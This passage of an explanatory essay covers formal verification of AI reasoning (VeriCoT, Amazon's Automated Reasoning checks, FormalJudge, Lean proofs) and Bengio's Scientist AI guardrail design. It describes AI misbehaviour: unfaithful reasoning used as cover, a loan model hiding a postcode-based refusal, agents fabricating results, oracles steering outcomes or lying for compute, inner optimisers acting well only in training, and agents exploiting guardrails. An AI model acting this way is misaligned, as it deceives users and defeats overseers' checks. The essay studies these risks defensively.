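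Adding the premise "Nobody else may work from home" makes step 5 valid. Any invalid step becomes valid if we add the premise "If the earlier premises are true, so is the conclusion." The solver's approval is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound unless somebody also checks where the premises came from.

### Supplying the missing premises

In 2023 Ling and colleagues proposed having language models judge each step of a chain of thought. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to check the steps instead. The solver first tests whether a step contradicts what has already been established, and then whether the step follows from it. If the step does neither, a language model proposes further premises, and the solver discards any that contradict the rest. A second language model can then judge whether the source supports the remaining premises. A step fails if it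 is ungrounded, contradictory or impossible to translate into logic.

Feng and colleagues tested reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and problems in US tax law:

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedicine | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that were right | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Chains that passed VeriCoT | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Passing chains with the right answer | 94% | 84% | 87% |
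| Chains that passed without added premises | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Chains that passed the better of two rival methods | 15% | 6% | 7% |

A pass is informative for the puzzles, which state nearly every premise. In biomedicine, a pass raises the chance of a right answer by only three percentage points. These figures also measure only whether the answer is right, and a chain can reach the right answer through a false step.

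The premises are the weaker part. For tax law, the language model acting as judge rated 84% of the commonsense premises acceptable. If an argument needed four such premises and each failed independently, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

### Checking answers against a company's rules

Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon made generally available in August 2025, is a commercial service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model translates the company's policy into formulas once, and experts can correct the formulas before customers ask questions. When the chatbot answers, three language models translate the answer separately, and a solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. By default,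 the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy.

In one example, a pensioner with \$35.40 asks whether she can afford to visit a park in low season. The chatbot says no, because the price after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax is \$35.75. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits for 60 cents each that count as a dollar. Using credits shrinks her discount, but if she buys 15, the total falls to \$35.34. The solver found this case, whereas two Claude models had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

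An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected. Their results make it possible to compare solvers with language models acting as judges:

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model judges | 35 | 400 | 8.0% |
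| Three judge and all agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| One translation, then a solver | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Three agreeing translations, then a solver | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |

When the solver checked only one translation, its approvals were hardly more reliable than a language model's judgment. Comparing translations produced most of the improvement, but it also eliminated nearly half of the service's correct approvals.

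An and colleagues report the service's "soundness" as 99.4%, meaning that 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. This is different from the soundness of inference rules, and a service that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge this and also report that the service approved only 15% of the right answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

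The argument for such caution is that an unapproved answer only goes back to the chatbot for revision or on to a member of staff. Amazon's service also wrongly approved fewer answers when a language model kept rewriting rejected ones to get them approved. The test set included 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. After up to ten rewrites, a single language model judge had approved answers to all 14, a panel of three had approved nine, and Amazon's service had approved one.

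Correcting the policy by hand helps too. For an airline's refund rules, several hours of work by experts raised the share of right answers that were approved from 25% to 45% and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. That test had only 62 cases, and the experts had seen about two-thirds of them while making corrections.

An approval covers only what the formulas can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

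### Checking what an agent did

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to AI agents, which book trips or edit files instead of only answering questions. Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most \$800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends \$750, but its flight lands on 16 March and its hotel booking starts on the 15th. FormalJudge reads the costs and dates directly from the booking records, and uses a language model only for facts that need interpretation. It then writes the user's requirements as formulas, and a solver finds that the trip meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule. FormalJudge ignores the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

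The table gives the average accuracy over seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in each method:

| Test | Language model judges | Language model writes a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Following users' constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

In a separate test, FormalJudge used a model with 7 billion parameters to detect deception by agents ten times that size, with over 90% accuracy.

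"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three leading language models, so an error that those models share would count as correct. The advantage over Python more likely comes from breaking the question into small facts than from mathematical proof, which Zhou and colleagues credit because it covers all possible inputs. Their explanation is doubtful because an agent's record is a single case with known values, and Python can also compare 750 with 800. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the language model misread the user's request or the record.

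### Models that learn to score steps

Translating every step is slow and often fails, so some researchers train a model to score steps directly. FOVER, a 2025 method, uses a solver and a proof checker to label steps in logic and theorem-proving problems as right or wrong, then trains a scoring model on those labels. The model also got better at spotting errors in ordinary-language reasoning, which no solver had labelled.

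*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) tried to explain why. It bounds a model's error on new tasks by the sum of the model's error on the training data, the error rate of the labels, a penalty for limited data and a term that grows with the distance $D$ between the training tasks and the new ones. $D$ is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of steps. If a simple program can tell formal logic from everyday prose 99% of the time, $D$ is at least 0.98. The bound is then close to or above 100%, so it guarantees almost nothing. The evidence for the improvement on ordinary reasoning is therefore still experimental.

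A scoring model also lacks the guarantee that made formal logic attractive. *Position* (2026), which favours combining language models with solvers, argues that translating steps for a sound checker keeps the guarantee for every step the checker accepts, whereas a learned judge provides only probabilistic soundness. Learned judges can be far too strict as well as too lenient. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), one rejected 56 of 103 correct programs and accepted two of 103 incorrect ones.

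### Mathematics, where the axioms are fixed

The split works best in mathematics, where the axioms are few and settled and a proof checker can test every step. The invariant subspace problem is a good example. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space of finite dimension, any linear transformation over the complex numbers keeps at least one line in place, which lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler parts. For decades nobody knew whether something similar was true in infinite dimensions, that is, whether every bounded linear operator $T$ on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space $H$ has a closed subspace $M$, other than $\{0\}$ and $H$, such that $Tx$ is in $M$ whenever $x$ is.

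In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample found by its model Claude, with a proof in Lean, a widely used formal language and proof checker. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent check. The auditors rebuilt the proof, traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems it depends on, and found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Three separately written checkers accepted the proof.

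No human has to read those 55,855 items to trust the result, but somebody must read the statement and its definitions, where a single word can change everything:

- **"Hilbert".** Per Enflo and Charles Read published counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class. A proof about some Banach space would have repeated their result.
- **"Closed".** Without this word, no counterexample could exist. Take any nonzero vector $x$ and form all finite combinations of $x, Tx, T^2x, \dots$ These make up a subspace that $T$ maps into itself, and it is never the whole of $H$. When the auditors deleted the requirement from the statement, Lean rejected the proof.

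A longer proof hardly increases the amount a person must read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in under two weeks, has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The theorem's statement fits in one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement in the proof matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the claimed proof runs to over 250,000 pages.

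Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof a few lines long look as though Lean had accepted it. The invariant subspace proof uses a later version, 4.34.1. Auditors run important proofs through several checkers because of bugs like this.

### Physics and law

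In physics, a checker can test the steps just as strictly, but the definitions also have to match the world. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate this with a particle of positive mass $m$ and velocity $v$. They define its kinetic energy as $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ and prove in Lean that it is never negative. If they had mistakenly written $mv^2$, Lean would still have accepted the theorem.

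One remedy is to try to prove other facts that should follow from the right definition. A 2 kg particle moving at 3 m/s should have a kinetic energy of 9 joules, but the mistaken definition gives 18. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend testing definitions in this way on special cases, limits and symmetries. They find AI weaker at writing definitions than at writing proofs, partly because no program can check whether a definition is right. Even when the definition is perfect, experiments are needed to check whether the physical model fits the real system. Formalising physics is still useful, and has shown that a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper missed some edge cases.

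In law, the axioms themselves are open to dispute. The airline's policy in Amazon's test offers a possible refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Elsewhere, the policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned these two provisions into strict rules that contradict each other, and the solver identified them as the source of the contradiction.

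A solver can find such a clash but can't determine what the airline meant. An expert can choose an interpretation for the chatbot to use, though a court might later disagree.

### When the translation changes the meaning

A solver checks only the formulas, so a mistranslation can make an invalid argument pass. This could easily happen in Ben's case, because many people who write "Employees may work from home if…" mean "only if", and under that translation step 5 is valid. Three language models might well all choose that reading, and comparing their translations would then miss the mistake, because it catches only errors that the models don't share.

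Translation error rates are low for sentences with one clear meaning. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into temporal logic, got 96.4% and 100% right on two strictly filtered test sets. At 96.4% accuracy per step, and with independent errors, it would translate an entire ten-step argument correctly 69% of the time.

But before testing, the researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. An ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation, so an error rate for it isn't well defined. For driving law, the main obstacle was that the law's terms didn't match the basic propositions available for the formulas.

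Even when a solver approves the output, someone therefore still has to compare the formulas with the original sentences. Amazon's service helps by displaying its rules in structured English and generating test cases. Comparing them is practical for a policy that a company translates once and uses thousands of times, but nobody will do it for every answer a chatbot gives.

### When the written reasoning is not the real reasoning

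A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems* (Pham, Tran and Bui, 2025) cites recent findings that language models' reasoning is often unfaithful and instead serves as a plausible justification for the answer.

In VeriCoT, Claude rewrote its failed reasoning using the solver's feedback. On the logic puzzles, the share of chains that passed rose from 45% to 60%, while the share of right answers fell from 76% to 74%. In biomedicine and tax law, pass rates rose by eight and ten points, and the share of right answers rose by about one. Rewriting improved pass rates much more than accuracy, as one would expect if the model was partly tidying up its justifications, though it could also have been filling gaps in reasoning it really used.

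Whether this matters depends on what people want to know. If they want to know whether a theorem is true, checking the proof is enough. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem would be just as valid if Claude had guessed it. If people have a complete specification of what an agent may do, they can check its actions and ignore its reasons, as FormalJudge does.

Checking one output is not enough to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a bank's rules allow, but don't require, staff to refuse loans to people below a certain income. A model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but writes that her income is below the threshold, so the rules allow a refusal. Both premises are true and the step is valid, so any checker would approve it. The bank could find the real reason by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.

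### Conclusions that are only probable

Most everyday reasoning isn't deductive. Suppose the chatbot had argued that nearly everyone who joined with Ana has finished the training, so she probably has too. That inference is sensible, but its conclusion can be false even if its premise is true. It can also stop being sensible if we learn something new, for example that Ana was on leave during the course. In deductive logic, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already follows.

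A strict checker treats such arguments as failures. VeriCoT would label the conclusion ungrounded, which was its most common reason for rejecting a chain. Amazon's service has a more accurate category for answers that are consistent with the rules but don't follow from them. For these, it shows one situation in which the answer is true and another in which it is false.

The alternative is to put the uncertainty into the premises, as probabilistic programs do. If 95% of the people who joined with Ana have finished, and nothing else we know sets her apart from them, then it follows that there is a 95% chance she has finished. A program can check the arithmetic, but no solver can test the second premise, because it is a judgement about everything the chatbot knows.

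No one can test the conclusion by looking at it alone, either. Even if Ana turns out not to have finished, the 95% may still have been right. The manager would have to collect many of the chatbot's 95% claims and count how many came true.

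## An honest predictor kept apart from action

By counting how many of a chatbot's 95% claims came true, the manager could learn whether the numbers were reliable, but not whether anything besides the evidence had influenced them. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so a chatbot may give a higher number because the manager hopes for one. Some researchers want to prevent this by dividing an AI system into two parts. One part only estimates what is true, and the other, which is ordinary code that people can read and audit, decides what to do with the estimates.

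Russell's formal oracles are the strictest version of this idea, because they only derive consequences from premises that people supply. They can't estimate how likely a plan is to hurt somebody unless the premises already contain the relevant probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build an oracle that learns those probabilities from data. No proof checker can verify a learned probability, so any guarantee has to come from how its developers train and use the oracle.

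### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how to bound the probability that an agent's next action does harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. They considered a set of theories, one of which is correct, and each of which gives an estimate of how likely the action is to do harm. Averaging the estimates can mislead if the correct theory is in the minority. The highest estimate is safer because it can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate.

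A big enough committee will include somebody who expects disaster from everything, so the method drops theories that the data have made implausible. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory $\tau$ after seeing data $D$ (its posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (its prior) times the probability it gave to the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)$$

The method ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, which includes that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three:

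| Theory | Posterior | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The posterior-weighted average is 5.2%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method drops C because its posterior of 10% is less than a fifth of the running total of 100%, and the bound on harm is 2%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method keeps C, and the bound is 40%.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the bound is correct at every moment. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. If it never does, the posterior stays above $\alpha$, and because the running total is never more than 1, the method keeps the true theory.

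This guarantee can require letting very unlikely theories block actions. If the true theory started with a prior of one in 1,000 and the designers want 99% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100,000, and any theory with a posterior above $\alpha$ can then block an action. The designers also don't know the true theory's prior, and if it is zero they have no guarantee.

In the paper's experiment, an agent could pull any of ten levers, up to 25 times, to earn rewards that depended on a hidden setting. A reward above a certain limit made the machine explode, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. The 1,024 possible settings were equally likely at the start, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little. Intermediate values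 of $\alpha$ did about as well as averaging the theories.

The method can also help against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the instruments record harm. While the instruments work, no data can distinguish these theories, so the method keeps both if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the system can block even the first attempt.

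### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

The 2024 paper left open how to compute such posteriors, how to define harm in ordinary language, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, the Scientist AI, intended to address these problems.

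The design starts by using software to rewrite every source in the training data as a true statement. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become plain facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation.

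A language model learns to continue text as its writers would, whatever their motives, while the Scientist AI has to explain why they wrote it. Whenever the data contain a claim X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The claim then counts as evidence for X, and its weight depends on how often people would make the claim if X were false.

For example, suppose a hotel's website advertises a heated pool. Half of similar hotels have one. Hotels advertise a heated pool 90% of the time if they have one and 30% of the time if they don't. The advertisement raises the probability that the pool is heated from 50% to 75%. Then two guests complain of cold water, which each guest would do 5% of the time if the pool were heated and 40% of the time if it weren't. The complaints lower the probability to about 4%. A model that only imitated hotel websites would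 still generate the claim that the pool is heated.

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. If the software files a faulty measurement as a fact, the system has a false axiom. Filing nearly everything as a claim reduces this risk, but it leaves the system with hardly any facts about psychology, history and politics from which to learn what a factual statement on those subjects means.

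### Predictor, Explainer and Guardrail

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. The training target is the posterior of an ideal reasoner who starts with a broad prior $P_0$ and has seen the data $D_n$:

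$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it aims only at this target. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the training too short.

For harder questions, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "A storm will arrive tonight". If the Predictor gives the storm a 30% chance, and gives closure an 80% chance if the storm arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the probability of closure is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 27.5\%$. Unlike a language model's chain of thought, these statements are used directly to calculate the answer. But the Predictor's probabilities still come from a neural network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

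The code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release is called the Scaffold. Before releasing an answer $q$, it uses the Predictor as a Guardrail by asking how likely a harmful event $H$ is if it releases $q$ and if it stays silent. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta = \max\{0,\ \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{say nothing})\}$$

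The Scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42, giving a $\Delta$ of about 3.7.

Because log-odds measure relative changes, a threshold of 0.5 would release an answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 60% ($\Delta = 0.41$) but withhold one that raises it from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 ($\Delta = 0.69$). The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is false if the user has swallowed the toxin and wants the antidote. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

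People decide what counts as $H$, and they can describe it in ordinary language. Bengio sees this as an advantage over designs that need a mathematical formula for harm. If an action is harmful under one of several plausible readings of a description, that reading raises the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that an optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because the Predictor doesn't optimise against it.

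### Training that never rewards consequences

Earlier proposals for AI oracles would have rewarded the machine for accurate predictions about the future, so it could gain by making its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast his team's result correctly. He can predict a loss, then play badly to make that happen. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said such an oracle might also lie now to get more computing power, or get rid of people to make the world simpler to predict.

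The Scientist AI's training must therefore be *consequence-invariant*. No part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what somebody expects to happen, when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, but training must judge those forecasts only by how well they match the ideal posterior. For example, a company would break this rule if it kept whichever version its customers liked best.

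The formal definition uses symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, and let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor $Q$ with its questions reshuffled in the same way. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$ for every such $\sigma$. The training process must also treat $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ alike at every update.

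Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number $z$ that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that $z$ will go up, that becomes the true probability. All such forecasts are accurate, so a Predictor with a hidden goal could push $z$ towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever $z$ is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

Swapping up and down changes nothing in the past or the prior. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

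$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

The Predictor that aims for 10 forecasts 3/4 at both $z = 5$ and $z = -5$, so it isn't invariant. But a Predictor that steers towards 0 forecasts 1/4 at $z = 5$ and 3/4 at $z = -5$, which satisfies the equation, so the symmetry doesn't rule out goals that are unchanged by reflection.

The design also requires only the training to be invariant, because a half-trained Predictor makes lopsided errors and will almost never be invariant itself. Invariant training doesn't favour a Predictor that aims for 10 over one that aims for −10, but this alone doesn't rule out either. The protection is strong only if a harmful outcome has many harmless counterparts that training treats identically. Bengio and colleagues call this condition a critical caveat but don't analyse how often it holds.

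### The safety theorem

Training involves chance, so the safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its Guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. These probabilities come from the ideal posterior $P_n$, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards that aren't evident from the data.

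The theorem groups Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, which measures how far they are from $P_n$. It then uses two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training,

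$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average across bands.

Suppose one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. The bound is then $10^3 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6}$. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is $10^9$ instead of $10^3$, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. With finitely many bands, some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ always exists, because no share can rise above 100%. The theorem is useful only if someone can show that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is much smaller than $1/R_{\text{shell}}$.

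The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose Guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The tiny figure depends heavily on independence, because a Predictor that doesn't recognise one kind of emotional manipulation could get all 10,000 turns wrong for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had that blind spot, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least about one in a thousand.

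An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating each possible question as a dimension in which a Predictor can err. It shows that dangerous combinations of errors become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows, provided that harm depends on only a few of them. The authors warn that this rarity can disappear if errors about harm hardly affect the training loss.

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small is that nothing in training pushes a network towards danger. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk at an AI safety meeting, uses Go as a comparison. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. AlphaZero still learned to win because its training rewarded winning. So even if dangerous networks are rare among random ones, that gives no protection when training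 rewards a dangerous goal, and the safety case depends on training never doing so, even by accident. Consequence-invariance removes the direct reward, but nobody has proved that this makes $C_{\text{bad}}$ small. Some property that training does favour, such as coherence or skill at long plans, might happen to go with danger.

Researchers could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but showing that it is small is much harder. A random network has practically no chance of predicting as well as a trained one, so researchers can't generate random networks and count the dangerous ones in the bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

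Anyone who doubts the argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches $P_n$, so the risk of the guarded system approaches the risk of an ideal one. This result does not apply to a Predictor whose training stopped early, and every Predictor used in practice will be of that kind.

### Premises and exclusions

Besides small values of $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$, the case for the Scientist AI relies on several premises that its authors argue for or simply require:

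| Premise | Reason given | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Some candidate model describes the world correctly | Ordinary language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific theory | The correct model is too complex to find |
| The future follows the same mechanisms as the past | Causal laws don't change | A new technology that works unlike anything in the data |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | One meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations and measurements | Subjects with few direct observations |
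| The prior and the data are neutral | Harmful data would be hard to select, and unlikely to arise by accident | Somebody who selects data to influence the posterior |
| The ideal posterior is safe behind its Guardrail | None in general; designers must check each use | Small risks that add up |

The last premise matters more than it may seem. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000, even though each one passed the Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget but leave the details to future work.

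The theorem addresses only hidden goals in the Predictor. It does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through carefully worded questions, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

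### Hidden optimisers

Even if training rewards only accuracy, the network might develop an inner optimiser, a process that pursues a goal of its own. This process could answer accurately during training and understate harm afterwards. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that an inner optimiser must produce a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm. Such a pattern is rare in every band, moves the Predictor away from $P_n$ and earns no reward.

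The training loss may do little to prevent harmful plans. Suppose training gives equal weight to a trillion possible questions and a harmful plan needs wrong answers to 10,000 of them. If each wrong answer adds 10 units of loss, the average rises by only one ten-millionth of a unit. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the weight, which increases the penalty, but the number of such questions is also vast. Most of the protection has to come from harmful plans being rare and from the absence of a reward for them.

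In a related experiment on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. All of the models could easily learn to identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance imitated dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signs to recognise that it is in training. An inner optimiser would need that ability to behave well only during training, though the researchers didn't find any model doing this.

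### Knowledge that the system can't put into words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out. Bengio would address it by phrasing questions in the factual form "X is true" instead of asking what a person would say. Because the Explainer's statements are in the same language as the data, he expects the Predictor to understand new statements as readily as language models understand new sentences.

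Bengio accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system might have worked something out and still answer "unknown". But he argues that people could trust it when it is confident. For uncertain events, they can ask whether the probability of harm lies between, say, 90% and 95%, since the ideal posterior gives that question a definite answer. A cautious Guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse.

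The proof behind this asymmetry assumes that the Predictor converges on $P_n$ for the questions people actually ask. The share of those questions that get confident answers $P_n$ doesn't support then shrinks toward zero. Such answers may still occur, and a rare question could be the important one. When an audience member asked which part of the programme was most likely to be difficult, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the unobserved statements drifts. If "this is harmless" gradually came to mean "people would call this harmless", the Predictor could give confident answers to the wrong question. He proposes tests that compare how the Predictor uses words with how ordinary language models use them.

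### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose people trust an AI so much that they vote for whichever candidate it expects to win. Then it can truthfully forecast a win for either one, and somebody has to choose. The 2026 design makes the Scaffold do this. The Scaffold looks for a forecast $q$ that the Predictor would still give after taking into account the effect of publishing it:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{ publish } q)$$

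If several values of $q$ satisfy this, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited rules, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. Sometimes no value does. For example, if people avoid a restaurant whenever an AI says it will probably be full, and crowd in whenever the AI says it probably won't be, every forecast will be wrong. The Scaffold can then publish the value that comes closest.

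This is a good answer to the worry that the Predictor would secretly choose the winner. The choice still has consequences, but it is now made in code that an election authority could read, and the authority could insist that the system give no answer.

### Approximate answers and clever agents

Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximation makes the Predictor less accurate without giving it a motive to mislead, and that a Guardrail can allow for errors with a safety margin. Choosing the size of that margin is difficult because their convergence results don't show how large the error is after a given amount of training. Sampling methods for probabilistic programs have the same weakness.

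A predictor's errors matter more when another AI system can learn to exploit them. LawZero's first planned product is a Guardrail for existing AI agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a clever agent could learn to propose actions the Guardrail wrongly accepts, and that a completely adversarial contest would be "hopeless". He wants the Guardrail to estimate its uncertainty and refuse an action when it is unsure. In the longer term, he wants to train the agent and the Guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the Guardrail's weaknesses.

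An agent built from the Predictor would use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then take the best one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, mentioned an old criticism of the plan, that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio said that the same mathematics can also make the agent safe, but the July 2026 paper does not cover agents. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, proposes making the system as intelligent as possible while limiting what it can do and how far it pursues goals. Turning the Predictor into an agent would partly relax both limits.

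*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that the plan doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded, and that a Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. This criticism is strongest for the agentic version. The critique also questions how an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design largely avoids that problem, because the Predictor treats its own published answers as events and forecasts their effects.

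### Cost and evidence

A safe design will make little difference if nobody can afford it or if it performs much worse than its rivals. Training a Predictor from scratch would be more expensive than fine-tuning an existing language model, but the guarantees require it. A Guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, but Bengio expects that a specialised one could be smaller. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more, while AI companies were together spending hundreds of billions.

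Bengio replies that the Scientist AI can use the same raw data, network designs and training techniques as current models, with a different objective. Bengio and colleagues also argue that an accurate Predictor could in principle recover all the information a language model has about the next word. The Predictor could therefore plausibly match the early stage of today's training, in which models learn from text. But it can't use the reinforcement learning that companies then apply to make models good at long tasks. Bengio expects it to learn instead from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next, but this is untested.

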